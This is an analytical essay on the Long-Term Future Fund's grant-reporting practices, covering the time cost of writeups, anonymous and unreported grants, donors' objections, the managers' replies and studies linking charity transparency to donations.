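Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), who managed the LTFF's sister fund, stated most plainly the argument that detailed reports take time from grantmaking. In *EA Infrastructure Fund November 2021 grant recommendations*, they said they were giving less detail than in the previous round because detailed reports "trade off directly with our grantmaking ability". They had 42 grants to report, worth $1.7 million according to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May-August 2021* (2021).

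Longer writeups leave fund managers less time to evaluate projects, but the loss may be smaller than it sounds. Ozzie Gooen, one of the LTFF's guest managers in 2021, estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate well enough to fund. A 600-word writeup might take two hours, including the exchange with the grantee, who sees the text before publication, and a 105-word writeup might take 20 minutes. These are guesses, since the managers did not publish figures for writing time. At those rates, writeups for 34 grants would take 68 hours at the longer length and about 11 at the shorter. In the time saved, the managers could evaluate five or six more $20,000 projects. The fund accepted 54 percent of the applications it seriously considered in late 2021, so about three of those projects would have received money.

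On these assumptions, the fund would be giving up detailed reasons for $2.1 million of grants to make about $60,000 more in grants. That looks worthwhile if hardly any donors, applicants or other funders read the reasons, but not if many use them. The estimate leaves out the effects of delay. An applicant who waits an extra month for a decision may take another job, and part-time managers cannot easily find another 57 hours when applications arrive all year.

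At the end of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund received $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field, and $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy. The total was almost twice what it had granted in the period, and Bergal guessed that small donors would no longer be able to sustain its grantmaking. Large institutions can question the managers directly, while small donors have to rely on what the fund publishes. The shift toward large funders therefore weakened the fund's financial incentive to publish long writeups, though Bergal did not give this as a reason for shortening them.

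### Describing the process instead

Between the short report of November 2019 and the long one of May 2021, the fund tried another way of being open, by publishing feedback from donors. In a 2020 survey, EA Funds asked donors how likely they were to recommend the LTFF to a friend or colleague. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), the average answer was 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, which the managers considered relatively low. Some donors who liked the fund gave it a low score because their friends had no interest in the long-term future, so the question was a poor test of satisfaction.

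In their comments, some donors wanted to know how the fund handled conflicts of interest, and EA Funds was working on a policy with stricter rules for grants to managers' personal acquaintances. Other donors would have preferred grants that were easier to understand, such as grants to established institutions, and EA Funds said it would consider a separate donation option for these donors.

A third group of donors was surprised by how many grants concerned risks from AI. They had probably not read a payout report, since a glance at its list of recipients would have shown this, and longer writeups would not have helped them. EA Funds instead removed the suggested default split between funds from its donation page, so donors had to choose each fund themselves.

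With the November 2020 round, the managers also promised to publish a description of how they made grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) said the document was meant "to help improve fund transparency" and invited questions on the forum for four days in December. Applications had tripled since the previous round, and each additional grant meant more work for managers who explained grants individually. This made a general description attractive, since they could write it once and update it occasionally.

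In the question session, the managers said things that an official description might easily have left out. Habryka said the fund lacked the capacity to judge whether an organization whose budget had grown to $1 million a year deserved that much from it. Another manager agreed that the process was "relatively lightweight" and did not provide adequate accountability for large grants. The managers disagreed about independent research. Some doubted that most people could do great work outside an organization, while others worried more about bad incentives inside established ones, especially universities. An applicant planning to work alone could reasonably conclude that the result might depend on who read the application.

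A donor cannot learn from this description of the process whether the managers chose well or which of their expectations came true, because the same process produces both good and bad grants. The description is also weak evidence about conflicts of interest. A manager explained on the forum that anyone with a possible conflict noted it in a shared spreadsheet, and that colleagues then decided whether that person should withdraw from the vote. Up to then, the colleagues had always agreed with the person's own view on whether to withdraw. The managers might have been scrupulous, or they might have been reluctant to overrule one another.

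The writeups of two grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, gave donors information they could not get elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund awarded CHAI $75,000 in September 2020, with a note that Gleave had stayed out of the discussion and the vote because he was a graduate student there. The fund's May 2021 report included another $48,000 for research engineers, with a note that Gleave had taken no part in the voting or final discussion, but this time without the reason. According to the explanation below the note, the managers had spoken to him early in the evaluation, and he had found the engineers' work quite helpful.

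This was consistent with the note, and it made sense to ask someone who had seen the engineers at work. But a donor who knew only that managers with a conflict of interest did not vote probably would not have guessed that one of them had supplied part of the evidence for the grant.

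## Anonymous grants and the decision to make public reports optional, 2020 to 2021

Besides taking up the managers' time, detailed writeups put some people off applying, as the fund heard during its November 2020 round. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), the managers urged such people to apply anyway. They already showed every grantee the writeup before publishing it, and they could also make the grant anonymously or refer the application to a private donor who did not publish reports.

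Applications jumped that round, so the reports were clearly not deterring most people. But the managers could not tell how many people the reports had deterred, or whether those people were better or worse than the ones who applied.

### The first anonymous grant

The fund made its first anonymous grant in that round, awarding up to $40,000 to a PhD student in technical AI safety. Gleave explained that the student's university salary was low enough to interfere with research, because the student could not afford things like a new laptop and was at higher risk of burnout. He thought the student had a strong research record and a clear interest in working on safety long term. The student was also applying to other funders and would return some of the money if those applications succeeded.

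Gleave left out the student's name, university and research topic. He said the student had a strong personal preference for privacy but did not explain why. The managers published the entry, with the student's permission, partly to let other applicants know that anonymity was possible.

The managers admitted that anonymous grants made it harder for donors to hold them accountable. They told donors that they had all supported the grant and that none of them had a conflict of interest. They had also asked Rohin Shah, a well-known AI safety researcher with no role at the fund, to review it. Shah thought the grant was clearly good enough to fund. His main concern was that the student might not work on safety after graduating, but he considered this a fairly minor risk.

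An outside review is useful because the reviewer has a reputation to protect and no stake in the fund's decision. The check is limited, though, because the fund chose the reviewer and donors read only a short summary of his opinion. The field is also so small that an outside reviewer may know the fund's managers well. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, another manager named both Shah and Gleave as examples of the good researchers CHAI had produced. A second reviewer would have strengthened the check but might also have learned who the student was.

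The managers asked readers whether they should make more anonymous grants, and whether an outside review was enough. Only one of the comments still visible under the EA Forum copy of the report addressed this. It came from a past grantee, who strongly supported anonymous grants as long as someone outside the fund reviewed them. The grantee wrote that a graduate student might not want colleagues to know about the extra money, and that without anonymous grants, people who valued their privacy might take less-public funding for work on other topics or leave research.

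### Reviewing the text, or going to a private donor

Showing grantees their writeups, the mildest of the three measures, let them correct mistakes and object to details they found too personal. The managers promised to respect grantees' preferences, but they also wanted to be as transparent as they could and did not promise anyone a veto.

Showing grantees their writeups before publication does not seem to have removed all criticism from the text. In May 2021 the fund published its worry about the lack of mentoring at AI Safety Camp, although the organizers would have seen the writeup first. The practice also did not help rejected applicants such as the EA Hotel.

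Referral to a private funder allowed much more privacy. The managers evaluated the application as usual, and if they liked it, they asked the applicant's permission to recommend it to a donor outside the fund. The donor could then pay for the project without disclosing anything publicly.

The Long-Term Future Fund also referred grants for reasons other than privacy. In the question session of December 2020, one of its managers said the reason was often logistical, because some grants were tricky for the host charity to make. Other grants needed more background than would fit in a brief public writeup, but the managers could explain it to one well-informed donor. The manager thought referrals therefore reduced the pressure to choose projects that were easy to explain.

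Referral ensures that donors don't fund projects they cannot see, but it moves the applicant from a fairly predictable process to one that depends on a stranger. A fund manager later acknowledged in a discussion about EA Funds that referral could bring more uncertainty and delay. An applicant who needs money for next month's rent may prefer an unwelcome public report to a second wait.

### Anonymity as an official option

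In February 2021, Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, formalized these improvised arrangements. He announced in *Apply to EA Funds now* (2021) that the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund supported anonymized grants. The funds still preferred to publish a report naming the grantee, to benefit donors and the wider community, but applicants could now choose between two alternatives.

Applicants could ask for an anonymized report. The fund would consider the request but might refuse, and the applicant would then have to choose between a public grant and no grant. Applicants could also ask for no report at all, in which case the managers would refer the application to private funders if it was good enough to fund. Under this rule, the fund always published some description of how its own money was used.

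Three weeks later, Vollmer included anonymized grants in *EA Funds is more flexible than you might think* (2021), a list of things the funds could do that might surprise people. He evidently thought many potential applicants still did not know about the option.

Under this rule, the fund's May 2021 report included a $33,000 grant to an anonymous researcher for work on safe exploration (letting an AI system learn by trial and error without doing damage) and two related topics. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager, wrote that the researcher would work closely with people at a large, established AI safety organization. He did not name the organization but disclosed that the researcher had worked there before.

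Hubinger was "only moderately excited" about the project itself and called the grant somewhat speculative. He supported it mainly because working with that organization would probably help the researcher become much better at AI safety research. Donors therefore learned more about the grantmaker's doubts from this entry than from many that named the recipient. A lukewarm opinion is easier to publish when future employers can't connect it to a particular person.

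He also explained that the fund granted anonymity only when it found the applicant's reasons compelling enough, as it had here. He understandably did not give the reasons, since they might have identified the researcher. As a further check, the fund asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI to look at the grant, and he thought it looked "pretty solid". Hubinger also said there were no conflicts of interest. The procedure was much the same as in November, although donors saw even less of the reviewer's reasoning.

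In the same period, the fund referred two grants worth $120,000 to private funders, equal to about 7 percent of the amount it granted directly. The managers did not say whether they did this for privacy, logistics or another reason.

### Reports become optional for everyone

Bergal and Vollmer announced the broader policy in a forum post dated November 13, 2021, though the first comments are from December 2. From then on, public reports were explicitly optional for anyone who applied to EA Funds.

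Declining a public report would "very rarely" affect the chance of funding for individuals and new organizations, and EA Funds would contact anyone for whom it made a substantial difference. It might slightly reduce an established organization's chance, but the organization could still accept a report and ask EA Funds to leave out individuals' names, which EA Funds was generally happy to do. If the managers were uncomfortable making a grant privately with EA Funds money, they might ask to forward the application to private donors they knew or to other large funders.

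The biggest change from February affected applicants who wanted no report at all. Under the old rule, the managers would have referred them to a private funder. Now the managers would usually pay the grant from the fund and refer applicants elsewhere only as an exception. Bergal and Vollmer did not explain what might make the managers uncomfortable. They also did not promise an outside review of unreported grants, although the fund had arranged one for both of the anonymous grants described above.

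On an application page, EA Funds encouraged people who preferred private funding to apply. They could request it by selecting an option on the form, without having to argue for it. In May, by contrast, Hubinger had stressed that the fund needed a compelling reason to grant anonymity.

When a commenter asked about the reasons for the policy, Bergal answered that several people had told the funds they weren't applying because they did not want a public report. She sympathized, especially with individuals, who might, for example, worry about future job prospects or not want it widely known that they were seeking money for mental health support.

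A writeup of a mental health grant would be particularly hard to keep discreet. Vollmer had explained in February that, for legal reasons, a grant had to benefit the public more than it benefited any individual. An honest writeup would therefore probably have to describe how the recipient's health affected their work, which they would want to keep private.

Bergal also wanted the LTFF to become a good default source of money for individuals and new organizations, and thought it could not do so if some people stayed away to avoid publicity. She concluded that "the benefits to funding more people outweigh the costs to transparency". Several commenters disagreed, both at the time and later.

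When the commenter suggested publishing at least the total spent on each type of private grant, Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even very broad categories. She guessed that most would agree to be included. A total can identify a grantee if the category has only one or two people in it, though Bergal did not make this argument.

The fund's next report, on its July 2021 grants, still had many long writeups, although Bergal and colleagues now told applicants that reports were optional.

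It is less clear how consistently EA Funds avoided using its donors' money for private grants. In April 2022 its new interim head assured a worried donor that private grants went to private funders. Yet in late 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund had made grants to two recipients who asked for no public report, and it listed its referrals separately. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues reported in *September-December 2021* that the EA Infrastructure Fund had left out two grants worth $11,667 at the recipients' request and referred five others worth $261,530. The assurance therefore fits the February rule better than it fits the funds' practice by the end of 2021.

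### How many extra applicants would justify the policy?

Bergal's conclusion depends on how many good applicants the policy attracts and how much everyone else loses from it. In the question session a year earlier, a fund manager had described some of the possible losses. The manager said that accountability usually makes organizations work better and that donors who know less about a fund will reasonably give it less.

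To compare these effects, suppose a fund gives away $4 million a year in 100 grants of $40,000, and moves from the February rule to fully optional reports. Each grant to a good new applicant replaces one of the weakest grants. If the new grant does 50 percent more good per dollar than the one it replaces, the fund gains as much as it would from spending another $20,000 on weak grants.

The losses can be expressed in the same unit:

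- Donors who trust the fund less send 2 percent of their donations, or $80,000, elsewhere. If the money does half as much good there, the loss is $40,000.
- Ten grantees who would have accepted a public report now decline one. If each report would have been worth $1,000 to applicants, donors and other funders, the loss is $10,000.
- The managers decide a little less carefully when no outsider will see the grant. If this makes those ten grants 5 percent less valuable, the loss is $20,000.

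The losses come to $70,000 a year, so the fund needs four extra good grants to outweigh them. At the LTFF's acceptance rate in late 2021, this means attracting seven or eight more serious applicants. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly loss | Gain per extra grant | Extra grants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $70,000 | $20,000 | 4 |
| Donations do not fall | $30,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
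| Donations fall by 10 percent | $230,000 | $20,000 | 12 |
| New grants are only 10 percent better than those they replace | $70,000 | $4,000 | 18 |
| The fund has more money than good applications | $30,000 | $60,000 | 1 |

In the last row, a new grant doesn't displace another, so all of its value is a gain, and a small fall in donations does no harm. This may have been close to the LTFF's situation. Hubinger wrote in the May 2021 report that he did not think AI safety was very short of funding, and that the fund could probably raise the money if it found good opportunities. If he was right, Bergal had a strong case for doing almost anything that brought in good applicants.

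The case for the new policy is weaker if the February rule was already working. Applicants who only wanted to keep their names out of a report could ask for an anonymized grant, and those who wanted no report could ask for a referral. The new policy's benefit is limited to good applicants whom neither option would have satisfied. Bergal did not say whether the people she had heard from knew about these options. If they did not, EA Funds might have attracted many of them by advertising the old rule better.

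The quality of the extra applicants is also hard to guess. They might be unusually good, because people with established careers have more to lose from publicity. They might also include people whose plans have flaws that outsiders' questions would expose. The managers would reject some of these plans, but public comments sometimes catch problems that a small committee misses.

Nobody has published the figures needed to replace these guesses. Bergal mentioned "several people" who had not applied, but EA Funds has not said how many such people applied after the change, how many of them it funded, or how their projects turned out compared with those in public reports. No one has measured how much the policy itself changed donations, or how much a missing writeup disadvantages the next applicant. It is also unknown how often declining a report changed a funding decision, or how many referred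 applicants received any money.

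## Donors' objections and the fund managers' replies, 2021 to 2023

The argument over optional reports took place mostly in the comments under the EA Funds announcement and continued there for more than two years. Most of the replies came from Caleb Parikh, who became interim head of EA Funds in spring 2022, and Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager who said he spoke only for himself.

### Totals without names

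Devon Fritz, a commenter, had asked for totals by category. Fritz thought one line would be enough, such as saying that the fund had spent $100,000 last quarter on mental health support. Bergal liked the idea as long as grantees could opt out. In spring 2022 another donor, worried that donations would go into "mysterious black holes", asked for an update.

Parikh answered that EA Funds was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgment, and that people who disagreed with a fund's scope could probably find a better option. But donors need to know a fund's scope to disagree with it. Fritz might have trusted the managers to pick the best mental health grants without wanting to fund any of them.

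A fairly simple way to keep a total from identifying someone is to publish a category only if it has enough people in it, as statistical agencies routinely do. Suppose a fund makes 12 unreported grants worth $240,000, and six of them, worth $60,000, are for mental health. With a minimum of five people per category, the fund could report the mental health grants on one line and the other six, worth $180,000, on another. If two of the mental health grantees objected, it could report all 12 grants as a single line of $240,000. Donors would then know how much money they could not trace, but not what it paid for.

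### Grants to friends

A later commenter asked why anyone would donate to "some mystery fund", and how donors could be sure the money wasn't going somewhere they found objectionable. Zhang replied that people who were uncomfortable with partly private reasoning probably shouldn't donate to the fund. He suggested they support good projects in their own networks, established organizations they trusted, or the new Longtermism Fund, which the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy managed.

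A commenter answered that trusting the managers' judgment was fine as long as donors could check the managers' decisions afterwards. Otherwise, the commenter said, the managers could be "giving money to charities run by your friends". Parikh replied that the vast majority of grantees accepted a public report and that the charity's trustees oversaw large grants.

The discussion became heated when someone wrote that "Don't you trust me?" is what a conman asks. Zhang said this hurt. He had tried to write a defense but found he could not prove his honesty without sophisticated audits and information he had no access to. He assumed, but had not verified, that Effective Ventures and the fund's large donors had good auditors. His critic then said that the accusation was not personal, and that the amounts were probably small and most of the grants probably good, but that an outsider had no way to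 check. Zhang thought this was perhaps too generous, and that people should assume fraud was about as likely as usual, not that the chance was zero.

Auditors and trustees are better at catching theft than favoritism. An auditor can confirm that $30,000 reached the person named in the file and that the right people approved it, but a grant to a manager's friend could pass both tests. Trustees concentrate on large grants, and most unreported grants were probably small ones to individuals. The main protection against favoritism was the managers' own conflict-of-interest procedure, and outsiders could not see how the managers had applied it to unreported grants.

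Zhang also argued that a charity could not publicly prove that no money had been misdirected without naming its donors as well as its grantees, which few charities do. A complete proof would require that, but most of the critics wanted less. A yearly total of unreported grants would at least have shown how large the problem could be. If those grants came to $200,000 out of $4 million, favoritism in them could affect at most 5 percent of the money.

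The policy also worried donors to the other funds. One donor to the Global Health and Development Fund, whose managers all worked for GiveWell, was 85 percent sure that GiveWell's public spreadsheet listed all its grants. But the notice that reports were optional covered all of EA Funds, so the donor considered giving directly to GiveWell instead. EA Funds could have avoided this by saying which funds made unreported grants.

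### A fund for "most people"

Zhang's advice to give elsewhere helps only donors who know the fund is asking for their trust. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, recommended that "most people" donate through a reputable fund. The first four of the eight funds on its list belonged to EA Funds.

A commenter contrasted this with Parikh's description of EA Funds as a place for donors who trusted its managers. The commenter argued that most people are in no position to judge the managers. Each fund's page listed reasons not to donate, but the possibility that the fund might not account for some of its grants was not among them. The closest was the EA Infrastructure Fund's warning about the independence of its grantmakers.

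One respondent conceded "a communication mismatch" but added that the animal welfare and global health funds were easier to understand than the LTFF. In 2024 another commenter linked to an archived page from April of that year to show that Giving What We Can still presented the funds in the same way.

One fund manager wrote that the LTFF's analysis was not comparable in rigor to GiveWell's, and apologized for ever having given the impression that it was. The average LTFF grant was about $40,000, compared with more than $5 million at GiveWell, so GiveWell could justify far more work on each grant. One donor had assumed the two were comparable, partly because of Giving What We Can's messaging, and later suggested a small label for riskier options.

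A former Giving What We Can researcher answered that the organization tries to help donors do the most good according to their own worldview, which may not mean directing them to the most thoroughly vetted charity. He also worried that warning labels could make a fund look worse than it was. These are reasonable arguments for recommending the LTFF, but poor reasons for leaving out a fact that some donors would consider important, especially when one sentence would have been enough to state it.

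### After FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors. Several commenters returned to the thread to ask whether the managers had reconsidered how much the public should trust organizations that don't show where their money goes. The replies did not address FTX directly.

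FTX's collapse in November 2022 weakened the kind of assurance the managers had offered, because FTX also had auditors, sophisticated investors and well-connected friends in the movement. A donor who might earlier have been satisfied to hear that serious people with access to the books were keeping watch could now reasonably ask what those people had checked. The comparison is loose, since FTX misused customers' deposits and a complete list of the LTFF's grants would not have exposed that.

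The commenter who had raised the possibility of grants to friends pointed out that mismanagement at EA Funds would tarnish the whole movement. This is a good reason for the managers not to treat disclosure as a private matter between them and their donors, since misuse of the money would also hurt organizations that had never dealt with the fund. Zhang suggested that anyone seriously concerned could plan an investigation of fraud at effective altruist charities, starting with advice from good auditors. He wasn't sure how valuable it would be, and he did not offer to organize it.

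### Would a public-grants-only option change anything?

The same commenter asked why EA Funds did not let people donate only to publicly reported grants. Parikh replied that other donors' money would probably cancel out the effect, since very few grants were private and a fairly small share of donors provided most of the funding. Giving What We Can, which by then handled donations to the funds, could add the option if enough people wanted it, though this would require some extra administration.

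Suppose a fund has $4 million to grant and its managers want to spend $200,000 of it on unreported grants. If donors restrict $2 million to public grants, the managers can pay for the unreported ones from the other $2 million and make the same grants they would have made without the restriction. The restriction changes the grants only if less than $200,000 is left unrestricted, so donors would have to restrict more than 95 percent of the total.

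The option would become effective much sooner if the fund also promised to spend no more than 5 percent of its unrestricted money on unreported grants, as the last column of the table shows.

| Donations restricted to public grants | Unreported grants without a cap | Unreported grants with the 5 percent cap |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
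| $3,800,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| $3,900,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| $4,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

Restricting an existing $1,000 gift moves $50 from unreported grants to public ones under the cap, but would almost certainly move nothing without it.

Parikh was probably right about the LTFF. At the end of 2021 it had received $4 million from two institutions, far more than it would plausibly have spent on unreported grants. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $5,026,513 to EA Funds, partly for operating expenses and partly for regranting through the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund. If one such donor leaves enough money unrestricted, small donors cannot change which grants the fund makes, even if they all choose the option.

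The commenter was not convinced, and argued that more donations lead to more grants of every kind, including private ones, just as buying meat raises the number of animals killed on average even if nobody can trace a purchase to a particular animal. This point is sound, but it also counts against the proposal. A restricted gift of $1,000 frees up $1,000 of someone else's money, so on average it adds as much to unreported grants as an unrestricted gift would. A donor who objects to such grants on principle would have to give elsewhere or persuade the fund to cap them.

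Parikh's reply doesn't account for donors who would give only if the option existed. Suppose donors withhold $80,000 each year out of distrust, and would give half of it if they had the option. The fund could then make another $40,000 grant without giving up any unreported grant. To show that it had respected the restriction, it would also have to publish its total spending on unreported grants, which is part of what Fritz had asked for. The option might therefore have been worth having even if it redirected no money, as long as the fund explained this to the donors who used it.

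### Safeguards proposed in December 2022

In a separate forum discussion in December 2022, a commenter who accepted some secrecy proposed published limits on it:

- The fund should always release some information, even if only "mental health support" and the sum. If an applicant is worried about job prospects, it can usually publish everything except identifying details.
- Conflict-of-interest rules should be considerably stricter when the public does not know the recipient.
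- Above a set amount, the managers should have to find explicitly either that they can disclose enough to keep the grant accountable, or that the reasons for it outweigh the loss of accountability.
- There should be a maximum size for each such grant, and a maximum share of the fund's money for all of them together.

The second rule deals most directly with the worry about grants to friends. Small communities often tolerate mild conflicts of interest because avoiding them all would leave nobody to evaluate the grants, but this is easier to defend when outsiders can see the result. The LTFF had already followed a similar principle with its first two anonymous grants by asking an outside researcher to look at each one.

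The third rule would take little work, since the managers would have to write down their reasons for only a few large grants. The caps would be harder to work within. A fund that gives away $4 million a year, with limits of 5 percent overall and $50,000 per grant, could make only four unreported grants of the maximum size. If six excellent applicants needed that much and wanted privacy, two would have to look for a private donor, as they would have done under the rule of February 2021. In exchange, the fund could tell its donors exactly how much of their money might go to unreported grants.

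A stricter critic in the same discussion welcomed these ideas but thought they might not be enough as long as others recommended the funds as "default giving options". This critic wanted EA Funds to at least promise not to make secret grants to other projects within Effective Ventures, because of the obvious conflict of interest. As far as the critic knew, EA Funds had not published what share of its spending was secret. The first commenter agreed that this share mattered a great deal in deciding whether the funds were a suitable default.

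The first commenter also suggested a jury of donors, picked more or less at random. The jurors would sign a confidentiality agreement, read roughly what a public report would have contained, and vote on whether the grant and the secrecy were each reasonable. The fund would commit in advance to publishing the vote totals, and grantees could remove people they knew from the list of jurors.

The two disagreed about which grants the jury should see. The critic wanted it to examine small grants to individuals, and feared that if the fund could hide names even from jurors, money might go to people with a known record of bad behavior. The first commenter preferred to start with larger grants but was open to a random sample of small ones. Seven jurors spending ten minutes on each of ten grants would need only about 12 hours in total. It might be harder to find seven donors who could judge the grants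 but did not know the grantees.

### Is the fund more open than its peers?

Zhang thought critics were judging the fund by a standard that hardly anyone met. He wrote that the fund was already "much more public than the vast majority of institutions", and he did not think part-time grantmakers should have to trace every dollar whenever someone online asked.

A comparison with Open Philanthropy gives his reply some support. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, looked at Open Philanthropy's largest grant in each of its 30 focus areas. These grants averaged $14.2 million, and 23 of them had one-paragraph writeups. In its least detailed report of 2021, the LTFF wrote about 105 words per grant, and those grants averaged $61,000. But Open Philanthropy mainly spends the money of a few very wealthy donors, who can ask it anything they like.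 The LTFF also asked the public for donations, so it had more people to answer to.

Grilo, who had given most of his donations to AI safety through the LTFF, wanted longer writeups from EA Funds too. He cited Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities and helps people start them, as an example of good practice. By his count, it published 81.8 words per $1,000 granted, compared with 1.57 in the EA Funds database. Zhang objected that the database left out the fund's longer reports. Grilo then took two of Zhang's grant writeups, which averaged 529 words, and divided that average by $76,000, the average grant across all of EA Funds. He got 7 words per $1,000, about 9 percent of Charity Entrepreneurship's figure.

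Zhang pointed out that the average grant size was too high for the LTFF, because the global health fund makes much larger grants. Grilo recalculated the average as $42,900 for the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which would raise the result to about 12 words per $1,000. Using the actual sizes of the two grants, $200,000 and $71,000, gives only 4 words per $1,000. The result depends heavily on which grant size is used, but Charity Entrepreneurship scores far higher on every version of the measure.

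Zhang had better arguments against comparing EA Funds with Charity Entrepreneurship. Charity Entrepreneurship listed 19 people on its website, many of whom studied an intervention in depth before anyone founded a charity to carry it out. EA Funds had two full-time employees and some contractors, and Zhang was almost the only one with the time and inclination to write for the public. At that level of detail, he would have had to write 500 to 1,000 pages a year. He asked Grilo which of his other posts he should drop to make time.

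He also thought that what matters is how much people know about an organization, which depends on whether they read what it publishes. He predicted that the average donor or forum reader knew significantly more about the LTFF than about Charity Entrepreneurship, and said a survey showing otherwise would change his mind. He had not read Charity Entrepreneurship's reports, and Grilo had only skimmed some of them. Grilo replied that transparency usually goes with good reasoning, so he took a lack of transparency as a sign of lower cost-effectiveness.

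Grilo's inference is weaker for a fund with two employees, which may publish little because nobody has time to write. Zhang's test also has a gap, since donors can know a great deal about a fund's reasoning and still know nothing about most of its grants. The two came closest to agreeing on a measure that would take less work, publishing the applications themselves with confidential parts removed. Zhang said EA Funds had started working on this but made no promises. He guessed that rejected applications would be more useful to readers than accepted ones.

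### An outside evaluation in 2023

Donors could also rely on Giving What We Can, which had seen some of the private records. It had long recommended the LTFF, and in 2023 it investigated whether the fund deserved the recommendation. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the researchers requested information from each organization, identified the questions that would decide the result, asked for comments on those questions, and then investigated them until they felt they could justify a decision.

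They spent about ten researcher-days, or roughly 80 hours, on each organization, including planning and correspondence. Gooen estimated that evaluating a typical $20,000 project takes ten hours, so the same time would have been enough to reassess about eight such grants.

Giving What We Can rated the LTFF as a top fund and decided to give it half the budget of its own new fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. It found that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more money. It also knew of no clearly better alternative, though it had evaluated only one other fund in the area, Longview's, which received the other half.

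They also found that the LTFF needed to respond faster to applicants and to improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality of its recorded grant reasoning". They attributed both problems mainly to a large increase in applications, which the fund had struggled to keep up with. Donors had mostly assumed that the managers had detailed reasons on file and chose not to publish them. In some cases, though, the managers had apparently not written much down, so a trustee or a jury of donors would have had little to check.

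Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, compared that fund, formerly the Longtermism Fund, with the LTFF. He thought the LTFF's processes had more room for improvement, though he did not conclude that its grants were worse. The LTFF made many more small grants and spent less time evaluating and explaining each one, but a donation to it was more likely to support a project that nobody else would have funded.

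Townsend could also check whether evaluators left criticism out of what they published, which outsiders can rarely do. Longview's internal reasoning discussed possible harms or the case against the grant in almost every case he saw, but the public reports left this out. He acknowledged that Giving What We Can was largely responsible, because it had written those reports. He found that the LTFF published less information overall but was more even-handed in what it published.

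The evaluators were not fully independent. Giving What We Can and EA Funds both belonged to Effective Ventures, and Giving What We Can handled donations to the funds it was rating. The researchers disclosed their conflicts of interest, limited expertise and limited access to information, partly because the LTFF had not been set up for outside evaluation. They did not state in their published takeaways whether any grants went to managers' friends. The rating applied only to the fund as it was then. According to Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* page, it has not yet evaluated that successor to the LTFF, which has a different team.

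### Do donors give more to open charities?

Several donors said the policy made them less likely to give. Research on other charities offers some evidence about how common this reaction is, but little of it concerns grantmakers.

The largest estimate comes from Candid, which publishes online profiles of American nonprofits and awards a seal to those that fill in enough information. *Transparency boosts contributions to nonprofits* (Sato, 2025) covered 148,786 organizations, 23 percent of which had a seal. Those with a seal in 2022 received 62 percent more in contributions the following year than those without one, after Candid's researchers adjusted for size, age, financial health, governance and the likelihood of being transparent. For nonprofits with less than $1 million in revenue or expenses, the difference was 61 percent.

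Candid has an interest in this result, and the effect is too large for the seal alone to explain. Sato estimates that a charity needs about 15 minutes to provide the basic information for the lowest level. If the seal caused the whole difference, a charity that raises $500,000 could gain $310,000 for 15 minutes of work, yet 77 percent of the nonprofits had no seal. More likely, energetic and well-run charities both complete their profiles and raise more money, in ways the adjustments do not fully capture.

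An earlier academic study of more than 14,000 nonprofits, Harris and Neely's *Determinants and Consequences of Nonprofit Transparency* (2021), also found that transparency predicted higher later contributions. The NonProfit Times reported a difference of 53 percent in *Accountants Prove Transparency Boosts Giving*, a headline that overstates what the study can show. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Transparency boosts donations even for struggling charities, study finds* reported that moving up one level, such as from bronze to silver, was associated with a 26 percent increase. Even poorly performing charities received more when they became more transparent. But Harris and Neely found that charities with stronger governance, better results and more professional staff were more transparent to begin with, and they adjusted for this as far as their data allowed.

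*The Impact of Transparency on Donations* (Wu and Bies, 2019) reviews earlier studies, some of which linked financial disclosure to higher donations while others found no significant relationship. In experiments, participants considered the information important, and financial disclosure sometimes made them more inclined to give, but there was no significant evidence that they actually gave more.

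Karlan and Wood's *The effect of effectiveness* describes a larger test, which used real fundraising letters from Freedom from Hunger, a nonprofit that supports microfinance. All the letters told the story of one person the charity had helped, and some also described scientific evidence of the program's impact. Overall, the evidence changed neither the share of people who gave nor the average gift, but people who had made large donations in the past did respond to it. The LTFF's largest donors may also have responded to evidence of impact, but they did not depend on public reports.

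Barber, Galle and Farwell (2021), in *Does Mandatory Disclosure Matter?*, studied what happens when charities do not choose whether to disclose. They compared changes in donations to charities affected by new disclosures with changes in donations to unaffected charities. When the law or an outside organization made fundraising costs public, donors gave less to charities with high costs and more to those with low costs. When the information was missing, donors did not seem to assume the worst. Rules that required charities to provide it only on request had no noticeable effect.

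These studies concern financial information, general profiles or evidence of impact, and none measures what a fund loses when it leaves a few grants out of an otherwise public list. The closest findings, from Barber and colleagues, suggest that the LTFF probably lost little money over its unreported grants, because most donors would not have noticed the omissions. The people who complained on the forum were unusually attentive. If most donors don't react to missing information, a fund that quietly publishes less over time will not learn from its donations that it has gone too far.

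## Reporting on hundreds of grants, 2023 to 2024

After its late-2021 report came out in August 2022, the LTFF published no payout report for almost a year. Bergal, the chair, had stopped requiring them. When she announced in August 2023 that she would step down, she explained that evaluating applications had overwhelmed the fund. She had switched to the grants database and hoped that individual managers would still publish explanations on their own. In hindsight, she thought it obvious that they wouldn't unless she actively encouraged them. Several people had told her they were disappointed.

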